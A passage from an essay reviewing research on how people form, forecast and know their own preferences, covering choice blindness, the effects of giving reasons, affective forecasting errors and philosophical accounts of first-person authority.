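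It is also unclear how long such changes last. The face experiments took place in a single session, so they show only that a swap can affect choices made a little later. Johansson and colleagues mention a 2013 study in which, a week before a national election, swapped answers strongly influenced how people intended to vote, but that result concerns intentions rather than actual votes. Sharot and colleagues (2012) tested whether choosing affected preferences three years later. To control for the artefact, they had the same people make choices on the first day and again three years later, after the second round of ratings. Izuma and Murayama were unconvinced, because the later choices may have been more or less noisy than the first ones. They also note that Sharot and colleagues didn't report that the spread after three years was significantly larger for the early choices than for the late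 ones.

### Thinking about why you like a jam

The swap experiments combine choosing with explaining, but explaining may also have an effect of its own. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate brands of strawberry jam and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than those who didn't.

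Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel explain the design in a teaching video. One group writes down reasons for liking or disliking each jam, while a control group writes about something unrelated, such as why they chose their college subject. The experimenter discards these sheets so that nobody has to defend what they wrote, and a second experimenter collects the ratings. They report an average correlation with the experts' ratings of about 0.6 for the control group and less than 0.2 for the group that gave reasons.

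In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. To explain this, Wilson and Schooler proposed that analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong features, while rating everything can make the options look more alike.

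But a student who disagrees with an expert about jam isn't necessarily wrong, since she may just have different tastes. Wilson raised this objection and tried to answer it by letting people judge their own choices. For *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 women a Monet poster, a Van Gogh poster and three humorous posters, including photographs of cats with captions. About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each woman could then choose a poster to take home. The experimenter left the room while she chose, and all the posters were rolled up with the blank side out, so there was little pressure to look sophisticated.

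In the control group, 20 of 21 women took a Monet or a Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied. This difference emerged after they chose, since they had rated the posters they were about to take at least as highly as the control group had rated theirs.

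### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Wilson and colleagues think that people notice the reasons they can easily put into words, and then adopt whatever opinion those reasons support. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope, or to complain that a Monet's subject is a haystack, than to say what is beautiful about the Monet. The women wrote down about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (an average of 1.95 and 0.92). For the art posters, the numbers were closer (1.59 for liking and 1.20 for disliking). The women's ratings also closely matched how favourable their reasons were, with an average correlation of 0.93.

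On this account, giving reasons temporarily changes how much each feature matters to people. At home, a woman stops analysing the poster and sees it as she usually would, so the joke matters less to her. The effect should be small when the reasons that come to mind are the real ones, as they probably are when someone explains why she likes a can opener. It should also be small for people who know the subject well, because their reasons are more likely to agree with their feelings. Women who had taken more art courses did seem less affected, but the study was too small to establish the difference.

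The satisfaction scores suggest that most of the disappointment among women who gave reasons came from something other than choosing a different kind of poster. If giving reasons does harm by leading people to the wrong poster, women who gave reasons and still chose a Monet or a Van Gogh should have been as happy as the control group. Their average satisfaction was -0.10, compared with 0.26 for the whole control group. Women who gave reasons and chose a humorous poster averaged -0.45, but there were only six of them among the 20 the experimenter reached, and one in the control group. The gap of 0.35 between the two kinds of poster, multiplied by the extra 25% of women who chose a humorous one, accounts for about 0.09 of the total 0.52 difference in satisfaction. With so few women, this is only a rough estimate.

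The drop in satisfaction is also hard to explain with a simple dissonance theory, which predicts that people will talk themselves into liking whatever they chose. Wilson and colleagues reply that without this effect, the women might have been even less happy with their posters.

They also warn against reading the study as an attack on all self-reflection. Other experiments suggest that people can focus on how they feel about something, without explaining it, and keep the same attitude. The women spent only a short time on their reasons, so longer reflection might have worked better. But in another of Wilson's studies, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

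### Is it better not to think at all?

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues made a stronger claim, which became popular in the 2000s. They argued that people make complicated decisions better after being distracted for a few minutes, because unconscious thought can handle more information than conscious thought. This goes well beyond what the jam and poster experiments showed, since the control groups in those experiments were free to think about the options and just didn't have to write down reasons.

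Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested the claim on 399 students in Amsterdam, using the conditions its supporters considered ideal. The students read twelve facts about each of four cars or flats. The best option had nine desirable features, the worst had three, and the other two had six. Each student made one choice after thinking it over and another after three minutes of word-search puzzles. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzles, a difference that could easily be chance. For first choices alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%. These first choices were 7.83 times as likely if distraction had no effect as they were if it had the sort of effect the claim's supporters had found in six earlier experiments.

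Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 published comparisons of choices made after distraction and after deliberation. Twelve significantly favoured distraction and four favoured deliberation, but those favouring distraction came from small, imprecise studies. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, which fell to 0.02 after a correction for results that had probably gone unpublished.

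The students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average. They may have made up their minds while reading, in which case the experiment compares only what students did after deciding. Counting desirable features is also a crude way to find the best flat. If Nora cares mostly about light, a dark flat with nine other advantages may be wrong for her.

The result therefore doesn't refute Wilson's claim, since nobody in the Amsterdam study had to give reasons. But it shows how easily small experiments on this subject can mislead, and samples of 49 students and 43 women are small. It seems plausible that giving reasons can change a choice, and Wilson's group reported this for jams, courses, posters and political attitudes, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

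### Discovering, distorting and committing

Suppose a friend asks Nora why she likes flat A, and she ends up liking it more than before. His question may have helped her discover something, such as how gloomy she gets in dim rooms. It may have distorted her preference by making her talk about the new dishwasher, which is easy to describe but matters little to her. Or it may have committed her, so that she now sticks to A because she has said that she prefers it. All three would look the same that afternoon, but they should look different later:

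| Effect of the question | Her preference some months later | Her satisfaction if she takes A |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Still stronger than before he asked | At least as high as if he hadn't asked |
| Distortion | Back to what it was before he asked | Lower |
| Commitment | Still stronger, perhaps only while she remembers her answer | Could be higher or lower |

The poster result looks most like distortion, because the women rated their chosen posters highly at first but were less satisfied a few weeks later. The swapped-face results can't be discovery, because the experimenter picked at random which faces to swap, and what people "learned" about their taste was false. These results fit commitment better. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people learn what they like partly from their own behaviour. If so, a person could construct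 a preference by treating her last choice as evidence of what she likes, and so commit herself to it without feeling any pressure to be consistent.

People in free-choice experiments may partly be discovering what they like. Chen and Risen pointed out that a choice tells the researcher something about a person's preferences. Johansson and colleagues add that it may also tell the person something, unless she already knew exactly what she liked. The woman who rated two posters 5 might realise as she chose that one was a 6 and the other a 4. Choosing would then make her second ratings more accurate without changing how much she liked the posters. But this can't explain why people gave higher ratings to holiday destinations they had picked when all they had seen was a string of nonsense.

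There is little sign that giving reasons helps people discover what they want. Even the women who had taken more art courses were no happier with their posters for having analysed them, and the students who studied every feature of every course moved further from expert opinion. Someone who wants to know which flat Nora prefers should therefore ask her to choose before asking her why. Explaining her choice then can't affect her first answer, though both the choice and the explanation may affect her answer if she is asked to choose again.

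## Can people predict what they will want and enjoy?

Nora took flat A partly because she expected to enjoy living there. She may be right that she prefers it, and even right about why, but still be wrong about how she will feel over the next year. Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast.

People usually want what they expect to enjoy, and usually enjoy it, but not always. Nora wants flat A if she is disposed to choose it, expects to enjoy it if she believes that living there will feel good, and enjoys it if living there does feel good. A smoker can want a cigarette that he doesn't expect to enjoy, and someone can look forward to a party and then be bored by it.

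### Two meanings of utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. Modern economists mostly mean decision utility. They have assumed that rational people who want to enjoy themselves will choose whatever they enjoy most, so their choices reveal all there is to know about utility.

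Kahneman and colleagues give the example of a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

People with normal memories can make similar mistakes, because they tend to judge a past experience by its worst (or best) moment and its end, and to ignore how long it lasted. For a painful experience, the rule is roughly

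remembered pain = (pain at the worst moment + pain at the end) / 2

If people remember pain as the average of its worst and final moments, they will remember pain that peaks at 8 out of 10 and stops there as an 8. If the pain continues for a while at 4, they will remember it as a 6, although they have suffered more in total. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman tested this on 682 patients having a colonoscopy. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than the examination itself. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. People generally choose to repeat the experience they remember as less bad, so they may choose the one that hurt more.

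Choosing the less enjoyable option isn't always a mistake. Nora might take a gloomy flat to be near her sick father. Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only to cases where someone has already judged that enjoyment is what should count.

### Why events matter less than people expect

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people often overestimate how strongly, and for how long, an event will affect their feelings, which they called the impact bias. In one of their 1998 experiments, some people read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Others read the article, answered two questions about how well written and how absorbing it was, and then rated their feelings. These readers felt much less bad than the first group had predicted.

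Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, ran a similar experiment with 365 people, and varied when the readers gave their ratings:

| | How bad, on a 9-point scale |
|---|---|
| Predicted | 4.92 |
| Felt immediately after reading | 4.33 |
| Felt after the two questions about the article | 3.41 |
| Felt after watching a neutral video for two minutes | 2.93 |

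Researchers have proposed two main causes of the impact bias. The first is focalism, which means thinking about the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. In a 2000 study by Wilson and others, college football fans overestimated how much their team's win or defeat would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. The error shrank, but didn't disappear, when fans first wrote out how they would spend their time in the days after the game.

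The second cause is that people neglect how well they adapt. If Nora loses flat A to another tenant, she will probably find reasons to be glad and start looking forward to living somewhere else, but she may not foresee this. Focalism already leads her to overestimate how often she will think about the flat, and neglecting adaptation makes her also overestimate how much those thoughts will still hurt.

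### Did the two questions mean the same thing?

In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some days later. When the time comes, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) objected in *Accuracy and Artifact* that people may take the first question to mean how they will feel when they think about the event. If so, their prediction and their later rating answer different questions.

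How people feel in general can differ a great deal from how they feel about a particular event. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their moods before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday moods were no worse than before, but they felt intensely sad, anxious and angry when asked about the attacks.

To test the objection, Levine and colleagues had students predict their happiness in the week after getting an exam grade. One group predicted and later rated their happiness in general. Another group also predicted and rated how happy they were about the grade itself. These are the averages on a 9-point scale:

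| Grade received | In general: predicted | In general: felt | About the grade: predicted | About the grade: felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 4.42 | 6.36 | 4.34 | 4.04 |
| As expected | 7.81 | 6.45 | 6.42 | 6.33 |
| Higher than expected | 8.27 | 6.55 | 7.33 | 7.78 |

The students badly mispredicted their general happiness, but their predictions of how they would feel about the grade were about right on average. (Most had been too optimistic about the exam, so only about ten students in each group appear in each of the lower two rows.) In a separate study, between 57% and 63% of students said they had taken the question about general happiness to be about how they felt when thinking of the grade. Asking about the grade first made it clearer that the general question was about something else. Among students with disappointing grades, this order cut the average error in predicting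 general happiness from 1.94 points to 0.63.

Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. On average, people overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about their happiness in general after a delay. The average overestimate was 0.37 when researchers asked after a delay how they felt about the event itself, and close to zero when researchers asked this immediately.

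Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Their corrections raised the last two figures to 0.53 and as much as 0.50. They also suggested that the extra questions about the exam had reduced focalism rather than cleared up a misunderstanding. Levine and colleagues answered that students who got the extra questions expected to think about their grade as much as the other students did. Even with Wilson and Gilbert's corrections, the error was still largest for general happiness after a delay.

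Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their lives overall, and clarifying the question reduced this error but did not remove it. They still disagree about how well people predict how strongly they will feel while thinking about an event. Among later papers, *Using emotion to guide decisions* supports the view of Levine and colleagues that people predict these feelings better than their general happiness, while *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that studies have variously found overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts.

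### Ordering next week's snack while hungry

People also make mistakes because they predict what they will want from what they want now. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. Each person chose between fruit and junk food, such as crisps or a chocolate bar, for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch, when they were probably full, and others in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry. Everyone knew whether the snack would arrive after lunch or in the late afternoon. There were 50 people in each group:

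| When ordering | When the snack would arrive | Ordered junk food |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 39 of 50 |
| Full | Hungry | 27 of 50 |
| Hungry | Full | 22 of 50 |
| Full | Full | 13 of 50 |

People took their future hunger into account, since they ordered more junk food for the late afternoon. But their hunger when they ordered also made a difference, although it would be irrelevant a week later. Economists call this projection bias, the tendency to exaggerate how closely our future tastes will resemble our present ones. We can write it as

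predicted liking = (1 - a) × liking in the future state + a × liking in the present state

An accurate forecaster has an a of 0, and someone who assumes that she will feel as she does now has an a of 1. We can estimate a roughly by treating the share of people ordering junk food as a measure of liking. That share was 78% for people who were hungry both times and 26% for people who were full both times, a difference of 52 points. Full people ordering for a hungry afternoon chose junk food 54% of the time, 24 points short of 78%, which gives an a of 24/52, or 0.46. The same calculation for hungry people ordering for after lunch gives 0.35. People may also have been more tired in the late afternoon, so hunger might not fully explain these results.

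When the snacks arrived, the researchers let everyone choose again. Of the 99 people who had ordered fruit, about 70 switched to junk food, while only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Projection bias can't explain this, because even people who were equally hungry on both occasions switched. Read and van Leeuwen think that people give extra weight to immediate pleasure. Suppose an apple is worth 25 units of pleasure when eaten and 200 in later health, while a chocolate bar is worth 100 and 100, and people count anything that isn't immediate at half its value:

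| | Apple | Chocolate bar |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a week ahead | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |
| Choosing on the spot | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 |

Someone like this orders the apple and then takes the chocolate, even if she predicts perfectly how much she will enjoy each. She may know she will want the chocolate and order the apple hoping to resist it.

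This makes it harder to say who chose badly. Most people eventually took junk food, so orders placed while hungry were closer to their final choices. Hunger helped if the right snack is the one a person wants when it arrives, but it probably did harm if the right snack is the one they would be glad to have eaten. Read and van Leeuwen measured what people wanted on two occasions, but not how much they enjoyed what they ate.

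### Expecting to stay the same

People may make a similar mistake in much longer forecasts. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, studied the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Participants reported how much they had changed in the past decade, predicted how much they would change in the next, or did both. People of all ages thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. They were also willing to overpay for future opportunities to enjoy the things they currently liked.

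If 30-year-olds expect less change than 40-year-olds remember, at least one group is probably wrong, and it may be only the 40-year-olds. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers relied on memories instead of measuring actual change. Memory can understate or overstate change. In Goethals and Reckman's experiment, students who changed their minds about busing remembered holding their new opinion all along, which would make change look too small. But Read and van Leeuwen describe research in which people remembered having been more liberal than they were, because they believed that people grow more conservative with age.

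The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, reported by the writer David Berreby. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 20% chance that her favourite food will change in the next ten years, and the same chance for her favourite music, hobby, friend and kind of holiday. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same. But if the changes are independent, the probability that at least one will happen is 1 - 0.8⁵, or 67%. So she can sensibly predict that each favourite will stay the same while expecting at least one to change. Berreby thinks that only the comparison of past and future personality change avoids this objection, and even that comparison depends on memory.

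A better test would record people's forecasts and measure the same people again ten years later. It would also have to allow for random error, or someone who correctly predicted no change could seem to have the illusion. Measured preferences shift somewhat over the years, so it would be a mistake to expect none of them to change. But the 2013 results don't show how large people's mistakes are.

### Wrong size, right order

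Suppose Nora predicts that her happiness will be 9 out of 10 in flat A and 5 in flat B, when it would actually be 7 and 6. She overestimates A's advantage by 3 points but still ranks the flats correctly, so if they cost the same, her mistake does no harm. The students waiting for their grades made a similar mistake. They predicted that their general happiness would be almost 4 points higher after a surprisingly good grade than after a disappointing one, but the actual difference was 0.2, too small to distinguish from chance.

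The impact bias is mainly an error about how much an experience will affect someone. People seem to be good at predicting whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, according to reviews such as Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* gives the example of knowing whether you will like sushi. This ability is enough for choosing between a holiday and a trip to the dentist, but it doesn't help someone choose between two flats they would enjoy.

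Correlations between predicted and actual feelings usually compare different people, so they are weak evidence of whether a person can rank their own options. Levine and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.28 across 16 studies, which means that people who expect to feel better than others do are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Levine and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.89 when students predicted how happy they would be about Barack Obama winning the 2008 election. But they pooled his supporters with his opponents, so much of the correlation could come from students knowing which side they were on. To test directly whether people can rank their own options, researchers would need each person to rate several options in advance and then try them all.

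When the better option costs more, it matters how accurately people predict the difference in enjoyment. Suppose each extra point of happiness is worth £50 a month to Nora. She expects to be 4 points happier in flat A, so she will pay up to £200 a month more for it, but the real difference is 1 point, worth £50. If flat A costs £150 a month more, she will take it and be worse off, even though she was right that she would enjoy living there more.

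They can also reverse the order if people exaggerate some features more than others. Suppose the light in A will lift Nora's mood by 3 points whenever she notices it, and the short walk to work from B will lift it by 2. She predicts both correctly. She expects to notice the light half the time and the short walk a fifth of the time, which gives A a benefit of 1.5 points and B 0.4. But once she gets used to the light, she notices it only a tenth of the time. Its benefit falls to 0.3, so B was the better choice.

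Levine and colleagues argue that predicting the strength of feelings matters most for many decisions, because people often choose by how good or bad an experience will be at its peak. That seems reasonable for a concert or a visit to the dentist, which people pay attention to while it lasts, but less convincing for a flat, where Nora will spend most of her time thinking about something else.

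## Why should a person's word about their own wants carry special weight?

When Nora says she wants flat A, her friend may ask why, but asking how she knows that she wants it would be odd. *Looking Without to See Within* (Blog of the APA, 2025) makes the same point about belief. We might ask someone why he thinks there is beer in the fridge, but asking how he knows that he thinks so would border on pedantry.

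Philosophers call this special standing first-person authority. The phrase covers two claims:

- People know their own wants better than others do.
- Others should defer to what people say about their wants.

Winokur (2021) keeps these apart, and uses "authority" only for the deference we owe people when they describe their current mental states.

### Knowing better and deserving deference

The claim about knowledge is easiest to defend for simple wants. In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne describes an office worker, Jim, who believes that he wants tea and that his colleague Pam wants coffee. He could easily be wrong about Pam, who usually has coffee at this time but today has already drunk it and wants a chocolate biscuit. He is much less likely to be wrong about himself, and he shows that he did want tea by drinking it and looking pleased. Byrne thinks we would more readily question whether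 Jim really wants to be chief executive or to stay single forever.

People can deserve deference about what they want even if they don't know their wants better than others do. Suppose Nora's sister has watched her choose flats and jobs for thirty years, and predicts her choices better than Nora does. The letting agent should still reserve the flat Nora asks for, because the choice is hers. Similarly, a chess player's move counts because it is her turn, even if a spectator understands the position better.

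This shows only that the agent should act on Nora's word, which he might do without believing it. Doyle, in *There’s Something About Authority*, defends a stronger kind of deference, a presumption that what people say about their current conscious states is true. Anyone who overrules a speaker must explain how the speaker went wrong. If Nora's sister says "No, you don't want A", she has to give a reason, for example that Nora is trying to please the agent. Even this presumption may not depend on special knowledge, because Kemmerling, in *First Person Authority without Glamorous Self-Knowledge*, argues that we can explain people's authority about their conscious thoughts without supposing that they know them in some extraordinary way.

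There are four main accounts of how people know what they want, or why we should believe them when they tell us.

### Detecting a want

According to inner sense theories, the mind has a mechanism that detects its own states, roughly as the eyes detect objects. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich described one in a 2003 book quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes. To produce the belief "I believe that it is raining", the mechanism copies "it is raining" from the person's stored beliefs and adds "I believe that" to the front. The same mechanism, or a similar one, does this for desires.

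Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, argue that people can't be working out their wants by observing their own behaviour, because someone sitting quietly, with no relevant behaviour to go on, can still say that they want to spend next Christmas in Paris.

The main objection comes from the philosopher Richard Moran. McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, retells Moran's thought experiment about a woman who detects all her own mental states perfectly, as a telepath might detect someone else's, but cannot affect them. If she said she wanted flat A, she would be right, but we could hardly hold her responsible for wanting it or expect her to change her mind if we gave her a good reason.

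This is a good objection to inner sense as a full explanation of authority, but people might still find out what they want by detecting it. Another problem arises if Nora constructs her preference while answering. Inner sense would then have nothing to detect until she had made up her mind, so it could not explain how she did so.

### Looking at the flats instead

Transparency theorists think that people learn about their minds by looking at the world. The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested in 1982 that someone who wants to know whether she believes it will rain considers whether it will rain. Byrne turns this into a rule:

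If p, believe that you believe that p.

Nora can apply this rule only to things she already takes to be true, so it works even though most facts are ones she has never heard of. If she wrongly thinks that flat A faces south, and concludes "I believe that flat A faces south", she is still right about her belief. The rule also explains why she can't learn what other people believe this way, because the direction a flat faces doesn't show what her friend thinks about it.

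Byrne expects a similar rule to work for wants, because people don't seem to lose one kind of self-knowledge while keeping the others. We don't meet people who know what they believe but have to infer from their scratching that they itch. His first attempt is "If something is the best option, believe that you want to do it", but he finds two counterexamples. A diner who prefers the Indian restaurant may also want to eat at the sushi bar, which isn't the best option. Another diner dislikes both cuisines and his companion, but goes to the Indian restaurant because the companion would otherwise take offence and refuse to publish the diner's poetry. He knows that he doesn't want to go, even though it is the best option. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", in the sense of pleasant or delightful. The new rule can fail, but it usually works because people tend to want what they find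 desirable.

Byrne argues that the rule is not circular, because people can find something desirable without first noticing that they want it. People deciding whether to join a discussion, for example, ask whether they will impress the others or embarrass themselves, not whether they want to join.

Moran gives reasoning a larger role. He thinks Nora settles what she wants by considering what is worth wanting, and that in a rational person the conclusion becomes the desire. Webber (2016) objects that this can work for desires only if people already have some other way of knowing them. Hunger seems to support Webber's objection, since nobody reasons their way into being hungry. Moran accepts that some desires arise without reasoning, but he thinks most of the desires we act on depend on reasons.

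Philosophers also disagree about whether this method counts as introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a requirement that introspection be direct, which would rule out inferring one's mental states from facts about the outside world.

### The cyclist on the sofa

The hardest cases for transparency arise when someone judges exercise desirable but doesn't want it. Byrne himself describes a man lying miserably on his sofa on a sunny day. The man knows that a bike ride would be enjoyable and would cheer him up, but he doesn't want to go. If he followed the rule, he would wrongly conclude that he wants to go.

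Byrne answers that the rule has exceptions, just as we don't expect rain from dark clouds if a trusted forecaster has promised a dry day. The man won't apply the rule if he believes that he intends to do something else, that he can't do both, and that the other thing is neither desirable nor better overall. He intends to stay on the sofa and sees almost nothing good about it, so the exception applies. Byrne suggests that if the man really wanted to go, nothing would stop him getting on his bike.

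This doesn't seem to cover every case. Suppose Nora thinks on Monday that a run on Saturday would be delightful, but she doesn't want to go and has no other plans that day. Because she has no rival intention, the exception doesn't apply, and if she followed the rule she would conclude that she wants to run. Yet she may know that she doesn't. Byrne could reply that she must think the run is good for her without finding it desirable, but the cyclist in his own example finds a ride desirable, partly for the enjoyment, and still doesn't want it.

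The question of what is stopping the man also relies on evidence a friend in the room could use. It may be a good way for him to find out what he wants, but it makes him look more like an observer of himself.

### Reading oneself like another person

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem introduced the idea of self-perception, that people infer their attitudes partly from what they do. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, goes further and argues that we use a single faculty to work out what both we and other people think and want. We just have more evidence in our own case, because we can hear our inner speech and see our mental images. So the person quietly planning Christmas in Paris has plenty to interpret, and the joke about the behaviourists doesn't work against this version of the view. A review of *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical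 Reviews compares Carruthers's view to that of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who thought in 1949 that knowing oneself differs from knowing others only in degree.

Carruthers's main example is a kind of experiment in which students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Some think they had little choice, while others sign a statement that they agreed freely. The essays are usually about equally good, but only the students who think they chose freely later report less opposition to higher fees. These students feel bad because they freely argued for something they consider bad, and they feel better once they report an opinion that fits the essay. If the researchers first ask how important the issue is, the students say it isn't very important and then report as much opposition as before.

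Carruthers argues that if these students could detect what they really thought, they would know they were lying, which should make them feel worse. He thinks it unlikely that they had changed their minds, because they report a new opinion only when asked, and he sees no plausible way for a question to create a belief. But people often seem to form preferences while answering questions about them. The students might likewise form a new opinion about fees when asked, and then report it correctly.

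A philosopher who commented on Carruthers's essay raised a different objection. Suppose Nora hears herself think "A is the one". To conclude that she wants A, she needs a reason to trust that her inner speech matches her wants, and she couldn't have checked this without another way of knowing them. Carruthers might reply that she can compare her inner speech with what she does next, as she would check someone else's words. The commentator also pointed out that proving people wrong about themselves doesn't prove that they are as wrong about themselves as about others.

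### Making it true by saying so

McGeer defends a commitment view. When Nora says she wants flat A, she commits herself to thinking and acting like someone who wants it. We depend on each other's words to know what to expect, so we learn to bring our actions into line with what we said. Nora is a bit like a cook who knows what is in the soup because she put it there. The view explains why we owe deference to responsible people in particular, and why we expect an explanation, an apology or a retraction when someone's actions don't match their words.

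McGeer agrees with Moran that people help to shape their own minds. Moran thinks that someone who has to manage her desires by means other than reasoning is alienated from them, but McGeer thinks most of us need such help. She discusses Farebrother, a clergyman in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*, who has been helping Fred Vincy win Mary Garth, although he loves Mary himself. When Fred goes back to gambling, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. Farebrother tells Fred about the temptation, which makes it harder for Farebrother to give in.

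One difficulty is that people often fail to do what they have committed to. If Nora says that she wants to exercise and never does, her commitment may explain why she feels guilty, but it doesn't show that she wanted to exercise. McGeer could reply that Nora keeps her authority as long as she can make her words and actions match again. But she can do that by going for a run or by taking back what she said, and only the run would help make her original claim true.

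### What the experiments can decide

The four accounts make different predictions about some of the main findings on self-knowledge:

| | People miss swapped choices | Choosers describe their choices better than observers do | Giving reasons changes preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner sense | Surprising, unless they forgot or hardly cared | Expected | No clear prediction |
| Transparency | Expected if both options have attractions | Expected | Expected |
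| Interpretive view | Expected | Expected, because choosers have more data | Expected |
| Commitment | No clear prediction, but they should stick to what they defended | Expected only if they set priorities early and kept to them | Expected if they commit to those reasons |

People who miss the swap seem to treat the photograph in their hand as evidence of what they chose, which seems to favour the interpretive view. But someone who detects her current wants perfectly could still forget which face she picked a moment ago. People's later choices tend to favour the face they wrongly accepted, and all the accounts can explain this. People may have committed themselves to that face, inferred that they liked it, or noticed its good points and come to want it. In the last case, an inner sense would correctly report the new preference.

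The accuracy of choosers doesn't settle the matter either, because observers in the experiments with homes and films saw every choice but couldn't hear what the choosers were thinking. A better test of the interpretive view would give observers recordings of the choosers thinking aloud. If Carruthers is right, the observers should then be much closer to the choosers in accuracy. To test the commitment view, researchers could ask all the choosers to write down their weights before choosing, and ask half of them to tell someone else as well. If this view is right, the choices of those who told someone should match their stated weights more closely.

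The poster experiment counts against Moran's view. The women who analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later, which shouldn't have happened if considering reasons settles what people want. The experiment counts less against McGeer's view, because the women chose in private and hadn't made any promises.

Although we can't tell from the evidence which account is right, the choosers' greater accuracy is reason enough to give Nora's word about her priorities some extra weight. But none of the accounts gives her the same authority about what caused her choice. A mechanism that copies her desires doesn't have to track what produced them, and considering the merits of flat A won't reveal the effect of seeing it last. Committing herself to caring about light from now on doesn't make it true that light influenced her choice at the viewing.

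### Can people do without introspection?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks people are poor judges of much of their own mental life, even when they attend to it carefully. Byrne mentions two of his examples: how vivid one's mental images are and whether one has sexist attitudes. A manager might sincerely say that she judges men and women alike, although her hiring suggests otherwise. Schwitzgebel also argues that people are wrong about what they see. Many think they see a wide area clearly at once, until they stare straight ahead and try to identify a playing card held off to one side.

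Byrne calls this an important corrective but warns against dwelling on it so much that we forget to ask how people know what they do know. For example, Jim may have no idea how vivid his mental images are and still be right that he wants tea.

Quassim Cassam, another philosopher, is less troubled by the limits of introspection because he thinks inference is a good source of self-knowledge. In a 2014 book he argued that people usually need evidence to learn what matters most about themselves, such as their values, character and deepest wants. This evidence can include feelings and daydreams as well as behaviour. In an example from the philosopher Krista Lawlor, a woman who wonders whether she wants another child notices that she lingers over her son's old baby clothes.

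This seems right about large decisions, but it weakens the claim that people know best. Inferences depend on evidence and assumptions, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments show that common-sense assumptions can be badly misleading. Kloosterboer describes the related view that people often see their own attitudes in a distorted way, and that their behaviour shows those attitudes more clearly. If so, a woman's sister or close friend may sometimes know better than she does whether she wants another child. They still should not decide for her, so deference may matter most on questions where she has the least special knowledge of what she wants.

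### How much access people think they have

Carruthers thinks people naturally assume that their minds are open to them. He suggested testing this with a story about Mary, who is deciding to go to the well for water but doesn't know she is deciding this. In unpublished pilot work by Clark Barrett, Shuar people in Ecuador found the story impossible.

In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2011), Kozuch and Nichols report five experiments, mostly with University of Arizona students, that found more modest beliefs about self-knowledge. They first asked 32 students whether people paying close attention to their thoughts could fail to know what was going on in their minds. On a scale from 1 (impossible) to 7 (possible), the average rating was 4.09 for not knowing *that* they were having a thought, feeling or urge, or making a decision, and 5.34 for not knowing *why*.

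But students did expect to know the causes of their decisions most of the time. In the second experiment, they agreed that they could usually see what led them to a decision (5.47 out of 7), and agreed less strongly about urges (4.69). The third experiment described the detergent and electric-shock experiments that Nisbett and Wilson had discussed. The students correctly expected people not to realise that a word pair had made them think of Tide (3.19). They wrongly expected people who took a dummy pill in the shock experiment to know that they had blamed it for their symptoms (5.23), when only 3 of 12 had reported doing so. Kozuch and Nichols excluded about half of the students because they had misunderstood the descriptions.

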